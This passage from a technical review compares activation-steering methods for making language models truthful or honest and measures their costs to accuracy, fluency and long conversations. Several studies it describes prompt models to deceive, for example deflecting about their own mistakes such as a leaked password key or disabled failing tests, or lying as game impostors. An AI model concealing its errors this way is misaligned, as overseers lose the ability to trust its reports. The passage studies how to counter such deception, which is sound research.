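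It is also unclear whether the hallucination vector steered the model towards hallucination or away from it. Ding and colleagues define their control score as the probability of the correct answer in one place and of the target behaviour in another. They took the dataset from Panickssery and colleagues, who treat hallucination as the target behaviour. If Ding and colleagues kept that convention, their results describe steering away from the truth.

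### Opposite signs, different costs

An earlier test by Panickssery and colleagues shows that the sign of the steering strength matters. They steered Llama 2 13B chat with strengths of +1 and −1 and tested it on 570 MMLU questions, ten per subject. They cut each question to two options and recorded the average probability the model assigned to the correct one.

| Vector | Unsteered | Strength +1 | Strength −1 |
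|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Refusal | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

Adding the hallucination vector hardly changed the MMLU score. Subtracting it, which steers the model towards truthfulness, lowered the score by six points, the largest fall for any of the seven behaviours Panickssery and colleagues tested. They conclude that steering does not significantly affect MMLU performance. That is hard to accept for this vector, because guessing would score 0.50 on this test and the fall removes almost half of the model's margin over guessing.

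Steering toward truthfulness also had a smaller effect than steering away from it. In a separate test one layer earlier, subtracting the vector lowered the probability of hallucinated answers from 0.54 to 0.42, while adding it raised the probability to 0.78.

The two signs allow a rough split of the side effect into linear and quadratic parts. If the change in the MMLU score is $a\alpha + b\alpha^2$ points, then:

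$$a = \frac{1-(-6)}{2} = 3.5, \qquad b = \frac{1+(-6)}{2} = -2.5$$

More than half of the loss in the truthful direction is therefore linear. Halving the strength would leave a loss of about 2.4 points, compared with 1.5 if the loss were purely quadratic. These figures are only illustrative because they rest on two rounded scores, but they show that even weak steering can noticeably reduce accuracy when the direction itself makes correct answers less likely.

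Subtracting the hallucination vector may lower the MMLU score by making the model more inclined to reject what it reads, including correct exam answers. Many of the questions used to build the vector contain a false premise, such as that a magical map from Harry Potter played a role in the First World War, and the truthful option rejects it. Adding the refusal vector also lowered the MMLU score, which fits this explanation, but no experiment has tested the explanation directly.

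On the same model, subtracting the sycophancy vector also raised the probability of correct TruthfulQA answers, from 0.60 to 0.62, but lowered its MMLU score by five points. Herbster and colleagues found a larger drop of 16 points in MMLU accuracy under honesty steering.

### Stable reasoning, unstable opinions

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, found much smaller effects on reasoning. They used five methods to steer Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B away from hallucination, away from bias or towards harmful compliance, then measured side effects on datasets unrelated to the target. They tested reasoning with GPQA, which has expert-level science questions, and ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions.

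They summarise side effects as the root mean square change across datasets, so gains and losses cannot cancel out. For reasoning, this figure stayed below 2% whichever behaviour they steered.

Three features of the study make this result less reassuring. The study discarded any setting that caused a KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions, which excludes the stronger steering most likely to do damage. (ITI reached 0.40 on web text in LLaMA-7B.) The figure is an average across methods, so one method could have done worse than it suggests. Models of this size usually score not far above chance on GPQA, so they have little accuracy to lose.

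Siu and colleagues distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the supplied text, from extrinsic ones, which neither the text nor the training data supports. Steering had little effect on extrinsic hallucination in Gemma and Qwen, although two methods improved accuracy by about 50% over the baseline in Llama. In Gemma, four of the five methods had a negative ratio of effectiveness to side effects. The side-effect measure cannot be negative, so those methods must on average have made hallucination worse.

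Hallucination steering changed other behaviour more than it changed reasoning. When Siu and colleagues steered against intrinsic hallucination, Gemma's answers to political questions moved left and Llama's moved right. Answers about social stereotypes also fluctuated widely, especially without the KL limit. Steering only when the prompt seemed relevant made Llama more likely to answer harmful requests, more explicitly biased and worse at moral judgments.

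Without the KL limit, side effects across all the datasets often more than doubled. A vector can leave science scores almost unchanged and still alter a model's political answers, so general-knowledge accuracy is a poor measure of overall side effects.

### Steering towards unrelated styles

The largest fall in MMLU accuracy comes from a study of steering for behaviours other than truthfulness. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire. The user describes a behaviour, and the tool generates examples with and without it. The tool then finds interpretable features that distinguish the two groups of examples and sets those features' activations to new values.

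Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answered 171 MMLU questions in 14 requested styles, such as humorous, concise and educational. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option, and a judge model scored that reasoning from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it matched the requested style.

| Model and method | MMLU accuracy | Coherence | Requested style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no style requested | 64.1% | 4.57 | 2.78 |
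| 8B, style in the prompt | 66.2% | 4.62 | 2.98 |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.24 | 3.34 |
| 8B, both | 52.9% | 2.52 | 3.86 |
| 70B, no style requested | 85.5% | 4.95 | 3.09 |
| 70B, style in the prompt | 86.9% | 4.95 | 3.11 |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 73.4% | 3.89 | 3.57 |
| 70B, both | 79.0% | 4.41 | 3.33 |

The loss of accuracy varied greatly by style. Sprejer and colleagues report that steering the 8B model towards "educational" cut accuracy from a control score of 66.1% in this comparison to 24.7%. Accuracy fell to 32.2% for "humorous", but only to 60.8% for "concise". With 171 questions per style, the standard error is under four points, so sampling noise cannot explain the large falls.

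Asking for the same styles in the prompt did not measurably reduce accuracy on average, so the styles themselves are compatible with correct answers. But prompting also changed the style much less than Auto Steer did on the 8B model (0.20 points against 0.56), and it changed the style by almost nothing on the 70B model. This smaller effect may explain part of prompting's advantage in accuracy. The combined method is a more informative comparison because, on the 8B model, it produced more of the requested style than Auto Steer alone and preserved more accuracy.

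Sprejer and colleagues tested only the default strength, so a weaker setting might have kept most of the style while harming exam performance much less. Their result shows that steering can badly damage exam performance, but it doesn't show that truthfulness steering does so at its usual strengths.

### Why exam scores and written answers can disagree

Sprejer and colleagues required their models to write out their reasoning, while Siu and colleagues had theirs generate a single token on multiple-choice questions. The studies also used different methods and steering strengths, but answer length alone could produce a large gap between their results. If each token had a 0.1% chance of permanently derailing the answer, about 26% of 300-token answers would derail. If all of those were marked wrong, accuracy would fall from 64% to about 47%, which is close to the drop Sprejer and colleagues measured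 on the 8B model.

Measuring accuracy by comparing the probabilities of fixed options can hide severe damage. Suppose a model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.6 and the other three 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and steering then moves half of each probability to nonsense tokens. The letters now have 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The correct letter still ranks first, so measured accuracy doesn't change, but a model sampling its answer would write nonsense half the time.

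Testing knowledge and writing at different steering strengths makes the results harder to compare. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers made open-ended text worse, so they limited the range. Their MMLU test used multipliers of ±1, while their published examples of steered text used ±2, so the MMLU scores don't measure the model's knowledge at the strength used for those examples. Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering methods have worked in constrained settings such as multiple-choice tests but show clear limitations under more thorough evaluation.

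Exam scores can also fall while the writing stays good. Panickssery and colleagues' MMLU score is an average probability, so it drops if the model becomes less certain, even if it still ranks the same option highest. This could partly explain the six-point loss for the hallucination vector. When they read samples of steered text, they found that its quality was preserved. A steered model may also answer in a sentence when the scoring requires a letter. Siu and colleagues had this problem with political questions, where so many answers fell outside the allowed options that they compared the options' probabilities instead.

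Accuracy on written answers is therefore a product of two quantities:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of valid answers} \times \text{accuracy among valid answers}$$

Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag. Their 24.7% accuracy could therefore mean that the model answered every question and was usually wrong, or that it gave a valid answer to only 37% of the questions and was right on those as often as before steering. They report that missing tags were strongly associated with incoherent text, which suggests that a lack of valid answers explains some of the drop. Only the first case would be a loss of knowledge, but in both cases a user would get a correct answer to about one question in four.

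## Whether setting the strength token by token lowers the cost

Several newer methods set the strength of the push separately for each token, and their developers usually report smaller side effects than with uniform steering. Smaller side effects alone don't show that a method is better, because it may simply push less on average. A user could get the same result by lowering α in uniform steering. By the theory described earlier, halving a weak uniform push keeps about half of the benefit and only a quarter of the harm.

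Setting the strength token by token may gain more truthfulness for the same loss of fluency, knowledge and helpfulness, or it may do no better than a weaker fixed strength. Telling which requires comparing it with fixed-strength steering at an equal gain in truthfulness or an equal loss in the other qualities.

Setting the strength token by token should reduce the harm from steering, because tokens that don't need correcting can be left alone. Suppose one token in five needs correcting, and the harm from steering a token depends only on the strength used. A perfect selector, which steers only the tokens that need it, would then have the same effect as uniform steering with a fifth of the harm. Real selectors make mistakes, so the actual reduction depends on which tokens they pick.

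### Three rules for the size of the push

Herbster and colleagues compared three rules on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. They wrote 50 training scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asks about it. The model answered each one twice, once with a system prompt telling it to report truthfully and once with a prompt to deflect. They averaged the activations over each answer and trained a logistic regression classifier to separate honest from dishonest answers.

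The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, give the steering direction $\hat v$, and its bias term gives a decision boundary $m$. A token with activation $h$ is at position $\rho = h\cdot\hat v$ along this direction, and the classifier classifies it as dishonest if $\rho < m$. The average positions of honest and dishonest answers are $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, and $\sigma^+$ is the standard deviation of the honest answers' positions.

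Uniform steering moves every token by a multiple of the gap between the two averages:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu^+ - \mu^-)\,\hat v$$

Steering to a target moves only tokens with $\rho < m$, and puts them all in the same place:

$$h' = h + (\mu^+ + \alpha\,\sigma^+ - \rho)\,\hat v$$

Steering by reflection also moves only tokens with $\rho < m$, but in proportion to their distance from the boundary:

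$$h' = h + 2\alpha\,(m - \rho)\,\hat v$$

In an invented example, the dishonest average is 0, the honest average is 4, the boundary is 2 and $\sigma^+$ is 0.5. A token starts at position 1. With α = 1, uniform steering moves it by the full gap of 4, to position 5. Steering to a target puts it at 4.5, half a unit beyond the honest average. Reflection moves it to 3, as far above the boundary as it started below.

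The strengths that Herbster and colleagues chose for honesty on Llama were much higher. Applied to the same example, they give:

| Starting position | Uniform, α = 4 | Target, α = 36 | Reflection, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average dishonest answer) | 16 | 22 | 16 |
| 1 | 17 | 22 | 9 |
| 1.9 (just below the boundary) | 17.9 | 22 | 2.7 |
| 4 (average honest answer) | 20 | 4 | 4 |

When the boundary lies halfway between the two averages, reflection moves a token at the dishonest average exactly as far as uniform steering does at the same α, so it is no gentler on clearly dishonest tokens. It barely moves tokens near the boundary. Steering to a target, by contrast, moves a token just below the boundary by 20.1 units but doesn't move one just above it.

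### Honesty and coherence scores

Herbster and colleagues tested the rules on 112 new scenarios with the deflecting prompt. They counted an answer as dishonest if it left out the mistake. Both scores are out of 100.

| | Llama, honesty | Llama, coherence | Qwen, honesty | Qwen, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prompt, unsteered | 93 | 95 | 94 | 95 |
| Deflecting prompt, unsteered | 24 | 94 | 31 | 94 |
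| Uniform | 75 | 89 | 80 | 93 |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 66 | 92 |
| Reflection | 62 | 89 | 54 | 93 |

Measured by coherence, setting the strength token by token brought no advantage. Uniform steering was as coherent as reflection on both models and scored 13 and 26 points higher on honesty. Steering to a target tied with uniform steering on Llama and did clearly worse on Qwen. The standard errors are about 3 points for honesty and 1 for coherence.

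Reflection might do better at higher strengths. On both models, the chosen strength for each token-by-token rule was the highest that Herbster and colleagues tried, so the point where more strength stops helping may be above the tested range. The same is true of uniform steering on Qwen.

These scores come from steering the prompt as well as the answer. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the generated tokens, honesty was between 38 and 47 for every rule on both models, and uniform steering no longer scored highest. They attribute this to prompt steering weakening the instruction to deflect before the model starts to write. TruthfulQA questions contain no such instruction, so the results may be weak evidence of how well each rule corrects a misconception.

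### Performance on ordinary tasks

The rules differ much more on tasks that have nothing to do with honesty. Besides MMLU, Herbster and colleagues used two tests of written answers. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares the steered model's answer to an open-ended instruction with the unsteered model's answer, so a win rate of 50% means no loss. In MT-Bench, a judge scores answers to 80 multi-turn questions from 1 to 10. These are the results for Llama with honesty steering at the strengths above:

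| | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 50% by definition | – | 82.2% |
| Uniform | about 9% | below unsteered | about 69% |
| Target | about 9% | below unsteered | 65.8% |
| Reflection | about 42% | close to unsteered | 78.9% |

The judge preferred the unsteered answer to the uniformly steered one about nine times in ten, even though uniform steering's coherence score of 89 suggested almost no harm. A win rate doesn't measure how much worse the losing answers are, so many of the losses may be small, but the 13-point drop in MMLU suggests that not all of them are.

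With both token-by-token rules, Qwen's scores stayed close to those of the unsteered model on all three tests. Steering to a target for honesty changed its MMLU score by only about 0.6 points. Herbster and colleagues single out an MMLU loss from uniform steering at its chosen strength when steering towards compassion, not honesty. The evidence that uniform honesty steering lowers performance therefore comes mainly from Llama.

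### When neutral text counts as dishonest

Steering to a target lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, more than uniform steering did, even though it was meant to leave harmless text alone. Herbster and colleagues traced the loss to the boundary the method uses to separate honest from dishonest activations. Llama's activations on ordinary MMLU and AlpacaEval prompts lie around or below that boundary, so the rule classifies neutral tokens as dishonest and moves them far beyond the honest average.

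This was unavoidable because the classifier's training data contained only honest and dishonest answers about the model's own mistakes. Nothing in that data determined which side of the boundary an exam question would fall on. On Qwen, the boundary happened to work better for neutral text.

Reflection is less sensitive to a misplaced boundary because it moves tokens near the boundary only slightly. In the invented example, a neutral token at 1.9 moves by 0.8 units under reflection and by 20.1 under steering to a target. The explanation therefore accounts for both the loss on Llama and the much smaller loss under reflection. A direct test would be to lower the boundary until neutral text lies above it and run MMLU again. If the explanation is right, most of the lost accuracy should return, though some dishonest tokens would also go uncorrected.

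### Comparing the rules at similar effects

The honesty scores above don't allow a fair comparison between reflection and uniform steering on Llama, because reflection raised honesty less (38 points against 51) as well as lowering MMLU less (3 points against 13). The theory gives a rough estimate of what weaker uniform steering would do. If the honesty gain is proportional to strength, uniform steering would match reflection's gain at a strength of about 3. If the MMLU loss is quadratic in strength, it would then be about 7 points. By this estimate, reflection's milder effect explains more than half of its apparent advantage on MMLU, but not all of it.

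A better comparison comes from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie. Herbster and colleagues ran it at the same operating points and found that the three rules had similar effects.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Honest answers on MASK | MMLU loss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 53.6% | – |
| Uniform | 77.1% | about 13 |
| Target | 81.2% | about 16 |
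| Reflection | 75.5% | about 3 |

Reflection achieved almost the same gain as uniform steering with about a quarter of the loss. This is the best evidence in the study that reflection has a better trade-off curve for honesty, at least on Llama. Steering to a target gained slightly more than uniform steering and lost slightly more, so it could be on the same curve as uniform steering. On Qwen, all three rules raised honesty on MASK from 63% to between 76% and 79%.

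The toxicity tests compared the two methods at several strengths. With a prompt telling Llama to be abusive, uniform steering raised the non-toxicity score from 20 to 85, and steering to a target raised it to 83. At that strength, uniform steering had an AlpacaEval win rate of 6%, while steering to a target had at least 44% at every strength tested. Weaker uniform steering would not have closed the gap, because its win rate was only 37% even at the lowest strength. The comparison is limited because Herbster and colleagues measured toxicity at layer 26 and the win rates at layer 29. The result is also for toxicity rather than truthfulness, and the boundary for toxicity seems to have caused no trouble with neutral text.

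### Pushes on correct reasoning

Deciding when to steer is harder for truthfulness than for toxicity, because true and false statements can look alike. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, measured how often this misdirects the steering while a model solves mathematics problems. They sampled ten continuations from each sentence where the model seemed uncertain. They labelled the sentence correct if all ten reached the right answer and fallacious if none did, and discarded it otherwise.

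One rule sets the steering strength according to each activation's position along the mean difference. It steered correct reasoning 0.394 times as strongly as fallacious reasoning, because the two groups overlap along this direction.

Their remedy has two parts. They replace the mean difference Δμ with Fisher's linear discriminant, which belongs to the family of directions that Sadeghi and Becker tested, and they stop pushing once an activation reaches the average of the correct examples:

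$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu, \qquad \eta(h) = \alpha\,\tanh\!\left(\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\mu_p - w^{\top}h}{\sigma_p}\right)\right)$$

Here η is the strength of the push, $\Sigma_W$ describes the variation within the groups, and $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of correct examples along $w$. An activation one standard deviation below this mean gets 76% of the maximum push, and an activation above the mean gets none.

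This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If correct examples follow a bell curve along $w$, half of them lie below their own average and still get pushed. The average push over all correct examples would be about 0.28α, however well the direction separates the two groups. Moving the cut-off below the correct average would spare more correct examples.

The full method also groups similar reasoning steps and gives each group its own direction. It steers only uncertain sentences early in a solution and makes the model write them again. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3 1.7B, including versions of the method with one part changed. HumanEval+ is a programming test, and none of the directions came from programming data.

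| | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.6% | 69.2% | 65.2% |
| ITI | 81.5% | 71.8% | 65.2% |
| Full method | 82.9% | 74.8% | 67.7% |
| With the mean difference instead | 81.5% | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Steering certain sentences too | 81.7% | 75.2% | 67.1% |

The version with the mean difference beat the unsteered model on all five of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, although it did worse than their full method. These results don't support their claim that mean-difference steering harms correct reasoning more than it repairs fallacies. The figure of 0.394 measures the size of a push, and correct reasoning can apparently stay correct after many pushes of that size.

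Not steering the sentences the model was confident about made no consistent difference to accuracy either. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's confidence, which makes such sentences hard to change for better or worse. Skipping them mainly saved computation, since the model has to write each steered sentence twice. On MATH500, steering every sentence raised the number of extra tokens from 107 to 233.

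This remedy is also in tension with the equal-KL tests, in which steering along the mean difference mostly did better. A method could use one direction to set the strength and the other to steer along. We can't tell from Wang and colleagues' experiments whether that would reduce the side effects, because they measured task accuracy and extra tokens but not fluency or general knowledge.

### Steering with feedback

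The methods so far base the push on the activation at one place in the model. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, steer at every layer and correct the push as the activation moves through the model. They use the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control-engineering tool that keeps a system near a target while penalising large corrections.

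At layer $k$, the target is a fixed multiple λ of the length $\mu_k$ of the mean difference. The push depends on how far the activation $z_k$ is from that target along the unit direction $v_k$:

$$u_k = \left(\lambda\mu_k - v_k^{\top}z_k\right)K_k\,v_k$$

The matrix $K_k$ accounts for how later layers will amplify or shrink the push. Computing it exactly would require a new calculation for every token. Skifstad and colleagues found that each layer responds to small changes similarly across inputs, so they compute the matrices once and reuse them. The rule pushes an activation towards the target whether it has fallen short or gone too far, with no decision boundary.

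They tested truthfulness on TruthfulQA, with these results for Llama 3 8B:

| | Truthfulness rate | Informativeness rate | True\*informative score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 47.4% | 97.4% | 46.2% | 64.7% |
| ITI | 59.1% | 90.1% | 53.2% | 67.2% |
| Plain activation addition | 65.3% | 90.8% | 59.1% | 46.6% |
| Simple feedback controller | 65.0% | 96.9% | 63.0% | 64.4% |
| Linear quadratic regulator | 65.8% | 96.7% | 63.6% | 65.0% |

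Skifstad and colleagues report that the true\*informative score improves by about 17% with their method and 13% with plain addition. Both figures are percentage points. Relative to the unsteered score, the improvements are 38% and 28%.

The regulator and plain addition reached almost the same truthfulness, which makes their side effects easy to compare. The regulator scored six points higher on informativeness and 18 points higher on MMLU accuracy. Milder steering can't explain this gap, because weakening plain addition would presumably preserve some MMLU accuracy but reduce truthfulness. The difference in informativeness was larger on Llama 3.2 1B, where both methods reached a truthfulness rate of 62–64%, but 91% of answers were informative under the regulator and 54% under plain addition.

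The regulator beats this version of plain addition in these results, but varying the strength may not be the reason. The regulator also steers every layer, while plain addition steers only selected ones. Its elaborate planning matters little on Llama 3 8B, where a simple controller with the same target did about as well. Both controllers use feedback to steer every layer towards a target, and either the feedback or the number of layers could explain their advantage over plain addition.

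The steering directions came from TruthfulQA's own questions, which probably inflates the gains. All the methods that need contrasting examples used the same examples, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

On larger models, the regulator was not free of side effects:

| | Truthfulness rate | MMLU change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, simple controller | 63.6% | −2.9 |
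| Qwen2.5 14B, ODESteer | 75.0% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, regulator | 80.8% | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, simple controller | 80.5% | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, regulator | 86.8% | −7.4 |

ODESteer, another adaptive method, moves activations by following a differential equation. Both models were most truthful with the regulator but also lost the most accuracy on MMLU with it, so here the methods may only be at different points on similar curves of truthfulness against accuracy. The regulator also slowed Llama 3 8B from 47 to 34 tokens per second, whereas the boundary checks of Herbster and colleagues had no measurable effect on speed.

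### Comparing whole curves

Matching two methods at a single point can mislead, because the method that does better there may do worse elsewhere. Skifstad and colleagues found such a case when they varied λ on highly toxic prompts. They measured the share of toxic outputs and the share of distinct word pairs, which falls when a model repeats itself. Without steering, 40% of Llama 3 8B's outputs were toxic and its share of distinct word pairs was 0.69.

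For a moderate reduction in toxicity, the simple controller was better. It reached 15% toxicity with a distinct-pair score of 0.72, while the regulator reached 13% with 0.61. For a large reduction, the regulator was better, reaching 1.3% toxicity with a score of 0.55, compared with 2.7% and 0.54 for the simple controller. With stronger steering, the simple controller's output became incoherent. Planning ahead therefore seems to help only when the steering is strong.

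*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) plots toxicity against MMLU accuracy for several methods across a range of overall strengths, with and without the paper's token-by-token scaling. It also tests MERA, which computes the smallest push that brings a predicted error below a threshold. MERA gave a better trade-off between toxicity and accuracy than ordinary ITI in every model tested. The paper's own scaling kept more MMLU accuracy than MERA at the same reduction in toxicity, except on Gemma 2 2B, where MERA was about as good as the scaled version of ITI. This is direct evidence that adjusting the strength can improve the trade-off, although for toxicity and not truthfulness.

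For truthfulness, the closest equivalent is Sadeghi and Becker's PopQA experiment. At an equal loss of correct answers, steering only on flagged questions had a large advantage in just one of three models.

A much simpler schedule may give some of the same benefit. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) steers only the first one or five positions, starting with the last token of the prompt. On OLMo 3 7B, this gave a better trade-off between refusing harmful requests and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, than steering every token. Steering more strongly partly made up for steering fewer tokens. When every token was steered, extra strength added little safety and greatly reduced accuracy. These results may not carry over to truthfulness, because a refusal often depends on the first few words, while a long factual answer can go wrong in any sentence.

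## Long answers and multi-turn conversations

Steering that does no visible harm to a short answer can still ruin a long one. If each token had a 0.01% chance of starting a permanent breakdown, such as a loop of repeated phrases, only 3% of 300-token answers would break down, but 45% of conversations in which the model writes 6,000 tokens would. A test on short answers would probably miss the problem.

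### How damage can build up

In this example, the harm comes only from the push that the method repeats at every new token, so such harm stops as soon as the steering stops.

Steered text also becomes part of the context, so an odd phrase or a false claim influences everything the model writes afterwards, even if the user switches steering off. Each repetition of a phrase makes the next more likely, because the phrase becomes easier to predict. The same process can also help, since a model that admits a mistake in its first reply may be less likely to deny it in the second.

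Steering can also have a less visible effect through the key-value cache. To avoid repeating work, a model stores a key vector and a value vector for every token at every layer, and attention heads use them when processing later tokens. Steering a token at one layer changes its activations in all the layers above, so it also changes the keys and values stored there. These altered entries affect the processing of later tokens even when the words are ordinary.

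Most experiments leave steering on throughout, so all three effects are present at once. Switching steering off partway through would separate them:

| Steering of later tokens | New pushes | Steered words in context | Altered cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Off, with the cache kept | No | Yes | Yes |
| Off, with the cache rebuilt from the text | No | Yes | No |

*From Passive to Persuasive* (2025), which steers models towards empathy and negotiation skills, uses part of this design. It runs two-turn exchanges with steering on both turns, neither turn, only the first or only the second. Comparing first-turn-only steering with no steering measures what carries over to the second turn. Rebuilding the cache before the second turn would also show whether the carry-over comes from the words or from the stored activations.

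### Honesty over five turns, compassion over ten

Herbster and colleagues tested their three steering rules in conversations between two copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One copy played the assistant, with steering and a prompt that told it to behave badly. The other played the user, without steering.

For honesty, they wrote 20 five-turn scenarios. In each, the assistant was responsible for a failure with several parts, such as publishing a live password key or disabling failing tests, and was prompted to admit as little as possible. The user asked about one hidden part per turn and pressed harder whenever the assistant played it down. For compassion, they ran 40 ten-turn conversations in which the user was in distress and the assistant was prompted to be dismissive.

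A judge model scored each reply, and two other measures tracked repetition between turns. The first, sentence reuse, is the share of sentences that closely match the meaning of a sentence from an earlier turn. The second is the share of a reply's distinct four-word sequences that already appeared in an earlier turn. Both rise even without steering, because each new turn has more earlier text to match, so the steered model's results are best compared with the unsteered model's.

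| Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty, 5 turns | Compassion, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Restored by all three rules | Restored by all three rules |
| Coherence | Held under all three rules, close to the unsteered model with an honest prompt | Held under steering to a target and reflection, declined under uniform steering |
| Sentence reuse and four-word sequences repeated from earlier turns | Most under uniform steering, less under steering to a target, least under reflection, which matched the unsteered model with an honest prompt | Same order |
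| Four-word sequences repeated within one reply | Below 5% under all three rules | Rose from about 4% to 18% under uniform steering, rose less under steering to a target, stayed stable under reflection |

Uniform honesty steering made the assistant repeat itself more from turn to turn, but its coherence score held up, so the repetition would not have been apparent from that score alone.

The results do not show that honesty steering is safer in long conversations than compassion steering. The honesty conversations were half as long, and the two tests differed in layer, strength and subject. Uniform honesty steering might also have made the model's replies incoherent by the tenth turn.

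In the honesty test, rules that moved the activations further also produced more repetition. Uniform steering kept the activations far beyond the average for honest answers in every turn, while the other two rules kept them much closer to it. This fits the idea that larger or more frequent pushes cause more repetition, but it doesn't show whether the repetition came from new pushes, earlier words or the cache. Herbster and colleagues steered every token, including the prompt, so all three were present throughout.

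They also tested honesty steering in Among Us, a game in which "impostors" lie to the other players over several rounds of discussion. When they steered only the impostors towards honesty, the other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with steering to a target and to 80% with reflection. They left out uniform steering because a general loss of ability could also make the impostors lose. They argue that this concern doesn't apply to the other two rules, but steering to a target had lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points. Reflection had lowered it by only about 3 points, so its result is better evidence that honesty steering keeps working over a longer interaction.

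### Twenty turns with a fixed vector

A longer test shows a much steeper decline, though for general concepts rather than truthfulness. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts, such as islands or pharmaceutical regulation, in 20-turn conversations. They ran 30 conversations per method and limited each reply to 300 tokens. After the opening request, the user asked a fixed series of follow-up questions that made sense only given the earlier replies.

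A judge rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and a score of at least 1 counted as a pass on that scale. The table compares the averages for the first three turns with those for the last three. Contrastive covariance steering, the paper's own method, filters out of the vector any variation that the target concept shares with other concepts. Linear-AcT transforms activations at several layers.

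| Qwen3-8B | On-concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| Unsteered | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

With contrastive activation addition, the concept appeared about as often as before, but the surrounding text degenerated into repetition loops. When a system prompt asked for the same concept, the replies stayed fluent but gradually dropped it. Even the best steering method lost 15 points of fluency that the unsteered model kept.

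The steep fall could be explained by a risk of breakdown that was the same at every turn, provided that breakdowns are permanent. A loop that stays in the context could make them permanent. The drop from 65% to 13% would then require 9% of the conversations that were still fluent to break down at each turn. For contrastive covariance steering, the equivalent rate is about 1% per turn.

Two features of the test probably made the decline worse. Xenos and colleagues chose each method's strength on the first turn, where contrastive activation addition already made about a third of replies disfluent. Their standard generation settings also always pick the most likely token and don't penalize repetition, so repetition is hard to stop once it starts. Herbster and colleagues instead sampled replies at a moderate temperature.

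Xenos and colleagues attribute the decline to steering with a persistent cache, which keeps the altered keys and values from turn to turn. But the steered words also stayed in the context, and the steering continued throughout, so we can't tell from this test how much of the damage came from the cache.

Similar loops appear when researchers steer models towards values in multi-turn conversations. In *Model vs. User* (2026), contrastive activation addition raised a Qwen model's repetition score from 0.09 to about 0.7 in two of the four set-ups that pitted self-direction against security. Repetition stayed at its normal level in the other two. When the trade-off was between universalism and power, the same model's repetition rose only when the steering favoured power. The number of turns alone therefore cannot explain the damage, which also depended on the direction of steering.

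### Pushes at paragraph breaks

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) found almost no accumulation with steering applied only at paragraph breaks. The method shortens the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer by adding a fixed vector that discourages self-checking, such as a paragraph beginning "Wait". In the main tests on Qwen3-1.7B, the added vector was as long as the activation, which is a very strong push.

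An answer contained about 36 of these pushes, covering 3–5% of its tokens. To see whether their effect changed over time, Vitenko steered the model on 120 mathematics questions and counted how many paragraphs opened by expressing doubt:

| Position in the answer | Unsteered | Steered | Random vector of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| Paragraphs 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
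| Paragraphs 16–20 | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| Paragraphs 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The effect had not faded by the 50th paragraph. These figures cannot show whether it grew, because doubt was already close to zero at the start. Repetition fell over the course of the steered answers and paragraphs stayed about the same length, which is better evidence against accumulating damage.

Vitenko also tested the cache directly, using 789 steered answers to hard questions. The model processed each answer twice, once with the pushes and once without. The words were identical both times, so any difference at a token that did not directly follow a push had to come from the cache.

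At tokens immediately after a push, the probability changed by a median factor of 793. At all other tokens, the median change was zero, and 99.1% of the probabilities changed by no more than 20%. Only 30 of these 1.9 million probabilities changed by more than a factor of ten. The answers averaged about 2,400 tokens, so roughly 22 of these other tokens per answer had a change above 20%. The cache therefore had some influence, but a small one compared with the pushes.

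The cache effect in Vitenko's test may have been small partly because of which layer was steered. Vitenko steered about 70% of the way through the model, so the steering could alter stored keys and values only in the last quarter of the layers. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B at layer 21 of 36, where steering can affect about 40% of the layers. Herbster and colleagues steered Llama at layer 26 of 80, where it can affect about two-thirds. The cache effect may therefore not be small in those two studies.

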